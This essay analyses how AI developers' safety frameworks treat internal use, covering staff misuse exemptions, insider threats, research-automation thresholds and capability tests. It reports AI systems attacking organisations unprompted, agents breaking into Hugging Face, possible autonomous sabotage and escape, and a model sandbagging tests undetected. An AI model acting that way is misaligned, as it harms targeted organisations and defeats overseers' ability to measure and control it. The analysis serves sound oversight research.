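More fundamentally, a cyberattack may not need a harmful user. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reports about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to breach organisations without being told to. A model with hacking skills and an internet connection can carry out an attack by itself, whereas one with biological knowledge needs somebody to do the laboratory work.

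If the model can act on its own, counting its tasks is a better way to gauge the risk than counting harmful users. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5,000 employees each give the model 200 tasks a day and that it makes a serious unauthorised attack in one task out of a million. The model would then make one attack a day on average, even if every employee were honest. Background checks would not prevent this. Access restrictions might, but only if they limited what the model could reach as well as who could use it.

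Google DeepMind could fairly classify this as misalignment rather than misuse, and it has other thresholds for misalignment. A model's hacking ability therefore creates no duty to review internal use unless the model also reaches one of those other thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework, by contrast, requires safeguards for internal use when a model reaches High cyber capability.

However, cyber damage is often easier to contain than an epidemic, and Google DeepMind expects automated defences and social adaptation to help if someone steals a capable model. Staff can also use such a model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable one, so limiting internal use has security drawbacks too.

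Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows how restricting release can reduce risk by limiting the number of users. In April 2026 it gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners and decided against general release, because broad access to the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws would have sped up attacks on major operating systems and browsers. But the decision also exposes a weakness in tying duties to release. When a developer withholds a dangerous model from the public, it excludes most outside users, and staff make up a much larger share of the people who can use it.

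### The developer's best reply

A developer can reply that exempting staff from the misuse duty reduces safety very little. Many misuse safeguards, such as user verification and action against accounts, solve problems that a company doesn't have with its employees, because it knows who they are and can question or dismiss them. Refusals would also hinder the people who test the model for dangerous capabilities. And the baseline controls apply to staff whatever the model can do, so exempt employees still face some control.

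The developer could add that a malicious employee may have nothing to gain from the internal model. If another company already sells an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the employee could do the same damage with that one. Google DeepMind makes this comparison when it assesses its own releases. Even Delaney and colleagues, who want much more reporting on insiders, ask a company to argue only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI and other tools.

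That reply works well when the internal model is ordinary, but much less well when it is the best in the world. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. For those six weeks, its staff could use a model that nobody outside could buy. Even after a release, a public model that refuses dangerous requests is no substitute for an internal version that answers them. The comparison should therefore be between what staff and the public can actually use, and it should be repeated for each important new model.

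Monitoring, one of the misuse safeguards Google DeepMind lists, is still useful when the users are employees, because the company can know who an employee is without knowing what they asked the model. A record of requests would show this if a person or an automated system reviewed it, and keeping one would hardly slow down honest staff. Google DeepMind may well keep such records already, since it gives background checks and access restrictions only as examples of its baseline controls, but reaching a misuse threshold doesn't oblige it to. The case for exempting staff from refusals and identity checks is strong, but it doesn't justify letting them use an unfiltered model without logging.

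### Evidence that would decide the matter

All of this depends on whether the baseline controls are good enough. Google DeepMind's framework states the company's conclusion on that question but does not include the assessment behind it.

Court cases show that insiders are a real problem, but they don't show much about this kind of insider. In March 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI technology while secretly working with two companies in China (Fortune, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*, 2024). Two more former Google engineers, and the husband of one of them, faced charges over secrets about a phone processor (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets*, 2026).

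A case at OpenAI is closer to the recruitment scenario. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that, according to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for an AI venture. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that information was widely accessible inside the company, and that anyone who could see the code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and other attackers.

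These reports describe charges, none of which involves a weapon or a cyberattack. If the charges are true, some people at AI companies will betray their employer, and outsiders try to recruit them. Using a model to attack the public takes a different motive, so the charges don't show that such people would do it. No insider is known to have done so, but that is only mildly reassuring, because models that could seriously help with an attack are new and a careful insider might leave no trace.

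Developers also differ on whether they have insiders under control. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, where the company said its ASL-3 security standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders and admitted that stopping them would take more investment than it had yet made. Anthropic was discussing security in general and Google DeepMind misuse in particular, so the two statements don't strictly conflict. But a background check could miss an insider capable of defeating Anthropic's security.

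Better evidence is available in principle, and much of it is on the list of things that Delaney and colleagues want companies to report. Each kind would replace one of the invented numbers above with a real one:

- *How many people have access.* A company could count those who can send requests to the model, those who can retrain it and those who can copy its weights, with a separate count for versions that don't refuse.
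- *How much the internal model adds.* Controlled trials could compare people who use it with people who use the best public models on biological or cyber tasks.
- *How often insiders get caught.* Testers could play the part of a malicious employee, with specialists helping them as a foreign intelligence service would, and see whether anyone notices.
- *How well vetting works.* Companies could report security violations and the number of staff they have investigated, although a trained agent may never appear in those figures.

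Tests with mock insiders would be the most informative, because the results don't depend on guessing how many malicious employees there are. Google DeepMind's exemption would look sensible for biology and for cyber misuse by people if 40 people could use the unfiltered model, it helped them little more than a public model would, and the company caught nearly every mock insider within a day. Even then, the exemption wouldn't look sensible for attacks that a model starts itself. If thousands of people had access and mock insiders could spend weeks getting help with a weapon unnoticed, the exemption would be very hard to defend.

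A favourable result would also need renewing for each new model, because a trial that found little added help from one model would be weak evidence about its successor. Delaney and colleagues warn that an argument based on what a model can't do is the kind most likely to fail as models improve. They want companies to give the details about insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because a description of the controls would help an employee trying to get round them. A regulator could then check Google DeepMind's claim, but the public would have to rely on the regulator's assessment.

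## How internal use entered the frameworks, 2023 to 2026

Developers have not always excluded their own staff from misuse safeguards. In the first safety framework, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to log and monitor employees' use of any model that could substantially increase the risk of a biological or cyber catastrophe. Over the next three years, it eased the internal requirements for models that reached a misuse threshold and added duties for models that could automate research. Google DeepMind reached a similar position in a different way, while OpenAI tied its internal safeguards mainly to cyber capability.

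| Date | Framework | What changed for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | Misuse safeguards cover staff as well as customers |
| December 2023 | OpenAI beta | A "Model Autonomy" category includes self-improvement |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | A threshold for machine-learning research appears |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | A threshold for AI research appears, and misuse safeguards for staff become lighter |
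| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | The deployment procedure centres on misuse |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | The AI research threshold splits into two levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Self-improvement becomes a separate category, and High cyber capability triggers internal safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | The ASL-3 security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Safety case reviews extend to large-scale internal use of research models |
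| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Regular Risk Reports begin, and many strict requirements become recommendations |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Reviews cover "high-risk" internal use, and the misuse requirement explicitly exempts staff use |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Anthropic rewords its research-automation threshold for the second time since February |

The versions in force in December 2026 appear to be Anthropic's 3.4, Google DeepMind's 3.1 and OpenAI's 2. OpenAI's is the least settled, as the company began rewriting it in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it did so because its models were approaching or reaching critical levels that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023. OpenAI was still working on a framework for its newer safety practices at the end of September, and it was still using the old ratings in November.

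### Anthropic's first policy covered its own staff

In 2023, Anthropic divided risks by whether they came from using a model or merely possessing one. The risks of use included misuse by employees, and the risks of possession included theft and a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use".

The safeguards came in levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model reached AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, if it either could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would then keep all internal requests and answers for at least 30 days, including those from training, and monitor them for harmful use or "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". The same records could therefore expose both an employee planning an attack and a misbehaving model.

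Anthropic thought an ASL-3 model would probably fail to survive in the outside world, and that simple security measures would probably stop it from stealing its own weights. When automated AI research first appeared in the policy, it was only in a tentative list of dangers for the next level, ASL-4. The worry there was that somebody else would steal the model and use it for AI research. Anthropic described a model whose weights would be "a massive boost to a malicious AI development program".

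### From self-copying to AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog why the company stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive as a reason for stronger safeguards in October 2024. The company had chosen that ability partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and it now thought the levels it had set didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards. If a model reached those levels, the company would instead run more tests and speed up its preparations.

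In the same update, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. The concern was now speed, because such models could cause "rapid, unpredictable advances in AI" and leave the company unable to evaluate new risks in time. Anthropic also thought that skill at AI research might be an early sign that models would soon automate research in other fields.

Although Anthropic was newly worried about progress outrunning its tests, the update also made some tests less frequent. The company had been testing every three months to catch improvements made after a model's initial training, and it moved to every six months because the shorter interval left teams too little time to improve their methods. It kept another trigger for testing, a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power. If research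 sped up, the company should reach that trigger sooner and test earlier, provided it measured its progress accurately.

In October 2024, Anthropic also began to treat staff and the public differently under its misuse safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, they had to withstand intensive attempts to bypass them before general release. For internal use, safety testing and use by sufficiently trusted people, the company asked for access controls and monitoring. It wanted safeguards to suit the people using the model, which is close to Google DeepMind's later reasoning, although Anthropic still required some safeguards for staff.

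In March 2025, Anthropic split the research threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically faster progress. The lower level, AI R&D-4, required the affirmative case.

### A note about insiders

In May 2025, Anthropic gave its clearest early reason for treating misuse and research automation differently when it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders it had excluded from this requirement were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

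For biological and similar weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that works on almost any request than through theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model added little to the risk. For AI R&D-4, it was mostly concerned about "AI systems engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" rather than theft. Such sabotage could happen even if no one stole the model and no customer used it.

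The reasoning about sabotage is stronger than the reasoning about weapons. An employee who stole the weights could publish them, giving many people a model without safeguards. The company couldn't recall the published model, whereas it can fix a jailbreak. Theft could therefore matter a good deal even if it is much less likely than a jailbreak.

### The 2026 rewrite

By early 2026, the research threshold was becoming difficult to apply. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to establish with confidence and required more subjective judgment than it liked. The company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That condition is much easier to check, because a company can compare two models without deciding whether either could replace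 a junior researcher.

Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. Anthropic's main argument for it was that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations alone. Its remaining promises to delay development apply to models at or near the research-automation threshold and depend on what competitors do.

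Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had said it might do so if competitors didn't make similar commitments. That is a fair point about the old promises, but it also means a promise about internal use always depended largely on the company's willingness to keep it.

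The third version of the policy also sets a separate threshold for sabotage. It depends on how heavily people rely on a model, what the model can access and how well it can act covertly. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to models used extensively inside AI companies, where they could influence the training of their successors. These criteria fit the danger of sabotage better than a research threshold does.

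The policy's treatment of misuse moved in the other direction. For chemical and biological weapons, it now recommends that developers argue convincingly that people can't do much more harm by using their products or stealing the weights. The recommended argument also covers malicious employees and the less restricted tools they have at work only at the research-automation threshold.

Anthropic makes the same distinction in its reporting rules. It promises to publish an analysis, which can include weapons risks, when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, it promises an analysis when the risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly greater than before. A model that was much better at weapons design and no better at anything else could therefore stay in internal use without triggering a report.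 Such a model is unlikely, because models tend to improve at many things together, but the omission shows that the company's main concerns about internal use were misalignment and automated research.

Anthropic has since explained the research threshold twice. In April, it clarified that the threshold refers to faster overall progress in AI, since readers could have taken the wording to mean more productive researchers. In July, it addressed the possibility that AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

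### Google DeepMind added the duty later

Google DeepMind had a research-automation threshold for about 16 months before it extended its safety case reviews to models used by its own staff. The first version of its framework, published in May 2024, included a threshold for machine-learning research. In version 2.0, from February 2025, the deployment procedure focused on misuse, which suited weapons risks but was a poor fit for a model doing research for the company itself.

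The September 2025 version extended the framework to large-scale internal use of advanced research models. The April 2026 version replaced "large-scale" with "high-risk" and exempted internal use from the misuse requirement.

The change to "high-risk" could matter a lot, because a small deployment can be riskier than a large one. Letting five engineers use a model to edit the code that trains its successor may be very risky, while thousands of employees using the same model to summarise meetings would put much less at stake. "High-risk" is a more sensible criterion, but it is harder for an outsider to check, because a company can count users more easily than it can measure risk.

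### OpenAI took a different route

OpenAI also began with a broad concern about models acting by themselves. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included self-improvement under "Model Autonomy", and version 2 made it a separate category in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the update would focus more sharply on the most important risks and set stronger requirements for reducing them.

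Those aims are too general to explain why High cyber capability triggers safeguards for internal deployment and High self-improvement doesn't. The reason may be that a misaligned model would need hacking skills to break out of its environment or disable the systems monitoring it, but this is an inference. The framework does address the dangers of self-improvement inside the company at the Critical level, where OpenAI requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to misalignment during internal use, since the old framework had only one sentence on alignment, but criticised the proposed safeguards as inadequate.

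After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI broadened its reasoning to cover risks that don't depend on a model being able to automate research. In August 2026, it wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The following month, it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) continues. By November, it was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

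### Why this trigger?

The developers' own explanation is that different capabilities cause harm in different places. Google DeepMind gives this explanation in the footnote to its exemption, and Anthropic gave a version of it in the note about insiders. It is the most convincing explanation, because sabotaged research can do lasting damage even if the model is never released.

Anthropic worried about AI research in 2023 because of theft, in 2024 because of speed and in 2025 because of sabotage, so its trigger did not simply follow from an earlier threat model. The reasons seem to have changed because the company came to better understand the several dangers that one ability creates. A sceptic could say that it had picked its threshold and kept finding new reasons for it, but that seems less likely, since Anthropic eventually gave sabotage a separate threshold instead of stretching the old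 one to cover it.

The history also suggests that automated research replaced an older concern, that a model might escape. Anthropic dropped self-copying as a trigger in the same update that introduced its research threshold, and OpenAI separated self-improvement from a broader autonomy category. A model could escape before release, so the older concern always applied to internal use. Research automation may have become linked to internal use because it replaced that concern. This is an inference from the order of events, and neither company gave it as a reason.

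Anthropic's threshold in principle covers automated research in several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons development, but the company is testing only AI research for now, partly for practical reasons. It thinks current models are probably best at AI research, finds it easier to assess, and expects faster AI research to bring on all the other threats sooner. Ease of testing helps explain why the company focuses on AI research instead of robotics, but not why a model that could help an employee make a weapon should be exempt from internal duties, since developers already test for that ability.

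#### Were the frameworks simply built for release?

Another explanation is that developers designed their frameworks around products and only later noticed what happened inside their own companies. This inference fits Google DeepMind fairly well. The company already had the research threshold, built its deployment procedure around misuse, and then extended its reviews to internal use.

A focus on release can explain why internal duties arrived late, but it doesn't fit Anthropic well. Anthropic had rules for internal use from the start, covering both malicious employees and misbehaving models, and later versions relaxed the rules about employees. The focus on release also doesn't explain Google DeepMind's current position, because by April 2026 the company was leaving out staff misuse deliberately. After it started thinking about internal deployment, it wrote the exemption into the next version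 of its framework and gave a reason, whereas we would expect it to have closed the gap if it had merely overlooked staff misuse.

#### Did developers want to protect their own research?

Restricting internal use takes computing power and can delay research. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If that applied to all of a company's internal AI work, the same chips would do about a sixth less work. Delays can set a company back further than the overhead does. Axios reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks, put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and stopped many research projects involving Astra or cyber capability until they met a tougher security standard.

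Companies therefore have an incentive to choose a trigger that applies late. The timing is consistent with this. In February 2026, Anthropic already had ASL-3 protections, which it now says it will maintain or improve for models that can help people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It judged that its newest model was still below AI R&D-4. The internal duty tied to research automation therefore did not yet apply, though a strict one tied to weapons capability might have. But the same timing would also fit the developers' own explanation, so the dates don't show which motive mattered more.

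The choice of research automation as the trigger is evidence against cost as the main explanation. Developers would most want free use of a model that can automate AI research, so a company trying only to save money would choose almost any other trigger. Barring most employees from asking an internal model about pathogens would barely slow down the company's programmers, while making them wait for a safety case before using an automated researcher could hold up its most valuable project.

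Cost better explains how demanding the duties are than why research automation triggers them. It could help explain why thresholds are high, why Google DeepMind reviews only high-risk internal use, and why Anthropic won't follow its strictest recommendations alone. Part of this is documented for Anthropic, which openly argues that pausing by itself could leave it behind and make the world less safe. No developer has said that it chose research automation as a trigger to protect its own research, and the public record gives little reason to think any did.

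## How a developer decides that the research-automation threshold is reached

Before anyone uses a model for real work, a developer can test whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. It's harder to test whether a model speeds up AI research, because that depends on how staff use it, how many chips they have and what else the company changed that year. Developers therefore combine tests with records of their own progress, then judge whether the threshold has been reached. Their definitions of the threshold differ a good deal.

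| Developer and level | What has to be true | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The model "has been used to accelerate AI development", and progress has sped up substantially | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | The human team |
| Anthropic, substitution | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Its research staff |
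| Anthropic, acceleration | AI capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research | The rate expected without much help from AI, and the fastest past rate without it |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Either a superhuman research-scientist agent exists, or a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024, for the second condition |

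OpenAI's High level is the easiest to reach, because a model can meet it by being a very good assistant to researchers who remain in charge. OpenAI treats this level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate and that its preparations for the Critical level should be well advanced.

The two definitions of full automation are similar, since a model that could replace any team at Google could presumably replace all of them. They differ on cost. Automated researchers that cost three times as much as human ones would meet Anthropic's condition but not Google DeepMind's.

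Anthropic requires progress to become twice as fast and OpenAI requires it to become five times as fast, while Google DeepMind doesn't say how much faster counts as "substantially". If progress became 1.5 times as fast, it would fall short of Anthropic's and OpenAI's levels, but Google DeepMind could defend saying either that its own level had been reached or that it hadn't.

### Twice as fast as what?

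In April 2026, Anthropic clarified the wording of its research-automation threshold. By its account, the February version was met if AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The new version dropped those dates and added a worked example.

In the example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). As Anthropic points out, doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the progress.

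The example implies that the pace of algorithmic progress would have to triple for overall progress to double, which is a more demanding test than "double" suggests. Automated researchers can improve algorithms quickly but can't quickly build more chips. If computing power still only tripled in a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to reach the 81-fold total, which is three normal years' worth of improvement.

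The April version compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, a rate nobody can observe. In July, Anthropic added a second comparison, with the fastest progress it had seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Progress now has to be double both rates. The trend also has to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it was enough that it "could".

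Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI made up the difference. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which satisfies the April comparison, but no faster than before the shortage, which fails the July one. Anthropic argues that in such a case the trend may well continue, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement.

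That is reasonable if the worry is that progress will outpace the tests, because tests that kept up with the old pace would still keep up. It is less reassuring about sabotage, since AI would be doing much of the company's research. Anthropic has a separate threshold for sabotage, but the July change still made the research threshold harder to cross.

OpenAI's 2024 baseline is easier to check because it is fixed and doesn't require imagining a world without AI. But OpenAI also requires the model to have caused the improvement, so it would still have to separate the model's effect from the effects of new chips and staff. No developer can compare itself with an identical company that didn't use AI. It could withhold AI from some teams for a while and compare them with the rest, but that would be expensive and would show the effect on those teams' work better than the effect on overall progress.

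### A threshold that only use can cross

Google DeepMind's acceleration level is circular. A newly trained model can't have reached it, however capable the model is, because it hasn't accelerated anything yet. Staff first have to use the model for research, which is the kind of internal deployment the threshold is supposed to govern. The duty to review internal use begins only after progress has sped up and the company has noticed.

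A company can apply a misuse threshold based on tests that estimate how much a model would help an attacker. If the threshold were written like the acceleration level, it would apply only after someone had used the model in an attack.

OpenAI's condition about the speed of model generations has the same defect, and here the delay can be estimated. In OpenAI's example, a new generation takes four weeks, which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024. The faster pace must last several months before the condition applies. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that about three years of effective progress would accumulate by then. That is consistent with "several months" meaning about seven, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace gives 35 months of progress. If "several" means three, the figure is 15 months.

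The post also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, offers no measure for comparing releases and doesn't say how long "several months" is. These criticisms are fair. Even on the shortest plausible reading of "several months", the company would make more than a year's progress before it had to act on this condition.

It may also be unclear which model has reached the threshold. A company that produced a new generation every four weeks for seven months would replace its best model about seven times. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into the company's workflows, "rather than the model alone". The sensible reading is that once progress has accelerated, all the models in use count, and so do their successors. But the framework's rules apply when "a model" reaches a level, so this reading could be disputed.

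A circular threshold is still useful. It covers continued use of the model after the acceleration has become visible, and it measures the pace of progress, which is what matters for the danger from speed. But it comes too late for sabotage, because a misaligned model could have damaged a safety study in its first week of use, long before anyone could measure a change in that pace.

### Do early warnings repair it?

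One fix is to define a level by what a model could do instead of what it has done. Google DeepMind's automation level, Anthropic's substitution condition and OpenAI's superhuman agent are all defined this way, so a company could in principle test for them before staff start using the model. But these thresholds are very high. Progress could double while people still did much of the research, so a company might well see dramatic acceleration before any model could replace all its researchers. OpenAI calls the superhuman agent its "leading indicator" of a fivefold speed-up, but the agent could easily arrive after the speed-up.

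Anthropic's policy has a more useful fix for this circularity. Its acceleration condition applies if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling, so a convincing forecast would be enough. But the fix works only if the company is willing to act on a forecast that would be burdensome to follow and easy to dispute.

Google DeepMind relies on alert thresholds, which can draw on test results and expert opinion. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level and prepares a response plan, usually built around new safeguards. But if it thinks the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the level, the plan may just be to move the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also means an outsider would learn fairly little from hearing that a model had reached an alert threshold, particularly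 as the framework doesn't publish the thresholds.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it can discover and use relevant facts about where it is running, and get around basic oversight, well enough that the company cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. This level avoids the circularity because the company can test for it before deployment, without waiting for research to speed up, and treats it as reached when in doubt. But the level concerns whether a model might act against its developer, so a well-behaved model that made research three times as fast could stay below it. The company would then depend on alert thresholds for any warning about speed.

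Anthropic dropped its lower research level, AI R&D-4, in the February 2026 rewrite, although it says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. It already has one simple trigger for its Risk Reports, which must cover any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A company knows from the first day whether it is using a model this way, so a trigger based on use needs no forecast or baseline. Such a trigger would probably also work for duties other than reporting.

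### What the tests can show

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an unusually detailed picture of how a developer tests for research ability. It describes five tests:

- *Debugging.* The model has to find and fix 41 real faults from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days.
- *Programming for OpenAI's hardware.* The model writes and speeds up low-level code, with checks that the code is correct and that the model hasn't cheated.
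- *Training a small model.* The model has one chip and tries to reach a target in the shortest training time.
- *Improving an existing model.* In five hours, again with one chip, the model chooses data and training methods to raise a small open model's score on a benchmark.
- *Data-science competitions.* The model takes on 72 problems, some of them published in 2025 and 2026.

Astra scored 78.05% on debugging, or 32 of the 41 faults. OpenAI regards debugging as a likely early sign of faster research, because faults waste computing power and researchers' time, and fixing them takes a lot of searching but no new infrastructure. However, the score doesn't measure how much faster research would become. If researchers lose one day in ten to faults like these, a model that fixed all of them instantly would make research only about 11% faster.

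The tests are also much smaller than the work they represent. The small training task shows that Astra can tune a training program, but OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't show that Astra could design and run the largest training runs. OpenAI has also had to replace older tests, one because models were nearing the top score and another because some of its problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Each replacement measures the current model better but makes it harder to track progress from earlier models.

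A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A finding that a model is below a threshold therefore depends on the model having performed as well as it could. When OpenAI pushed Astra to sandbag in deliberate stress tests, the model was able to underperform without detection, though OpenAI found that it was generally less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. OpenAI's framework calls for test methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

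### Why developers use their own records

Google DeepMind may use information about its own progress in AI research, alongside tests, to judge whether it is near a research-automation level, because it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It thinks weapons are different. Attackers might work much harder than the company's own testers to get dangerous help out of a model, so tests for weapons risks have to err on the side of caution.

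The reasoning is mostly sound. Few organisations could put an AI researcher to better use than a leading AI company, and real projects involve much that a five-hour test leaves out, such as choosing what to study and dealing with other teams. Work records also offer some protection against sandbagging. If a model failed its tests on purpose but did excellent work for staff, anyone who compared the two would see the contrast.

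Companies that put in equal effort may still get different results from the same model. One might reorganise its research around AI agents while another mostly uses them to tidy up code. The second company's records would show only a minimum of what the model can do for research, and someone who stole the model might get more out of it. The records also exist only once staff have used the model, so the circularity matters more the more a developer relies on them.

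Staff can also misjudge how fast they work. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, but Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high.

### From automation to speed

Suppose a research project takes 100 working days and AI removes 50 of them. The project now takes 50 days, so it goes twice as fast. In general, if AI removes a share f of the time, the project can speed up by a factor of at most

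$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, and it applies whenever something speeds up only part of a job.

| Share of research time removed | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 67% | 3 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

The real speed-up is usually smaller, because AI needs time to do its share and people need time to check it. If AI does 80 of the 100 days of work ten times as fast, that share takes eight days. With the remaining 20 days of human work, the project takes 28 days, a speed-up of 3.6 times instead of 5. If people also spend ten days checking the AI's work, the speed-up falls to 2.6 times.

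The formula shows roughly how much automation each threshold requires. To meet OpenAI's fivefold condition, AI has to remove at least 80% of the time it took to produce a new generation in 2024. That leaves at most four of the original 20 weeks for everything AI can't remove, including training time on the chips. If the necessary training runs took five weeks, no number of automated researchers could meet the condition. In Anthropic's example, where algorithmic progress has to triple, AI would have to remove at least two thirds of the time that goes into improving algorithms, and more if extra research brings diminishing returns.

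Under the formula, raising automation from nothing to 26% increases the greatest possible speed-up from 1 to 1.35, while raising it another 26 points from 64% to 90% increases it from 2.8 to 10. A company that only watched its speed might therefore see little change for a long time and then a great deal at once. Its share of automated work would rise more steadily and give earlier warning, if the company could measure it well.

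### Anthropic's 26%

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

The formula needs the share of time that AI removes, but the index measures how much of the work Claude leads. Putting 26% into the formula therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's research can be at most 1.35 times as fast. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so AI doesn't remove all of the time it used to take. Claude also saves time on work that people lead, which the index doesn't count.

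These errors have opposite effects and could be large. Suppose supervision takes half the time that people used to spend on the work Claude now leads, and Claude saves nothing elsewhere. AI then removes 13% of the total time, which speeds up the work by at most 1.15 times. If supervision takes a quarter of that time and Claude also saves 30% on everything else, AI removes about 42%, and the maximum speed-up is 1.7 times. The supervision and savings figures are invented, but both results are consistent with the same 26%.

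Claude may lead some work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as an extra experiment that was not worth a week of a researcher's time. This work raises the index without shortening existing projects, though it may still lead to discoveries. The index also doesn't measure how long the company's chips take to finish an experiment.

Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. A model could bias the index upward by overrating its contribution or downward by hiding it. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be only a rating error, so the index is decent evidence that automation is growing fast, though weak evidence of how close Anthropic is to doubling its rate of progress.

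### Findings so far

In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the AI R&D-4 threshold but warned, as it had for Opus 4.5, that the threshold was getting harder to rule out. The threshold's definition has since changed, and in September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

The burden of proof also seems to have changed. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold, so difficulty in ruling one out was a problem for the company. The current policy treats the research threshold as crossed "if we determine that" one of its two conditions holds, so the threshold can now remain uncrossed when Anthropic is uncertain. The company's broader promise to publish its reasoning in Risk Reports partly offsets this change, because readers can see how close Anthropic thinks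 it is to the threshold.

In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three models in that family reached High in self-improvement. Astra's debugging score in September was below what OpenAI calls its "indicative threshold for High capability". OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller models released later that month, didn't reach High.

OpenAI was announcing progress towards automated research at the same time. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This doesn't contradict the ratings, because an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, and the High level depends on how much a model helps every researcher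 at the company, not on whether it can complete certain tasks. But the two descriptions are close enough that the rating depends heavily on where OpenAI sets the threshold.

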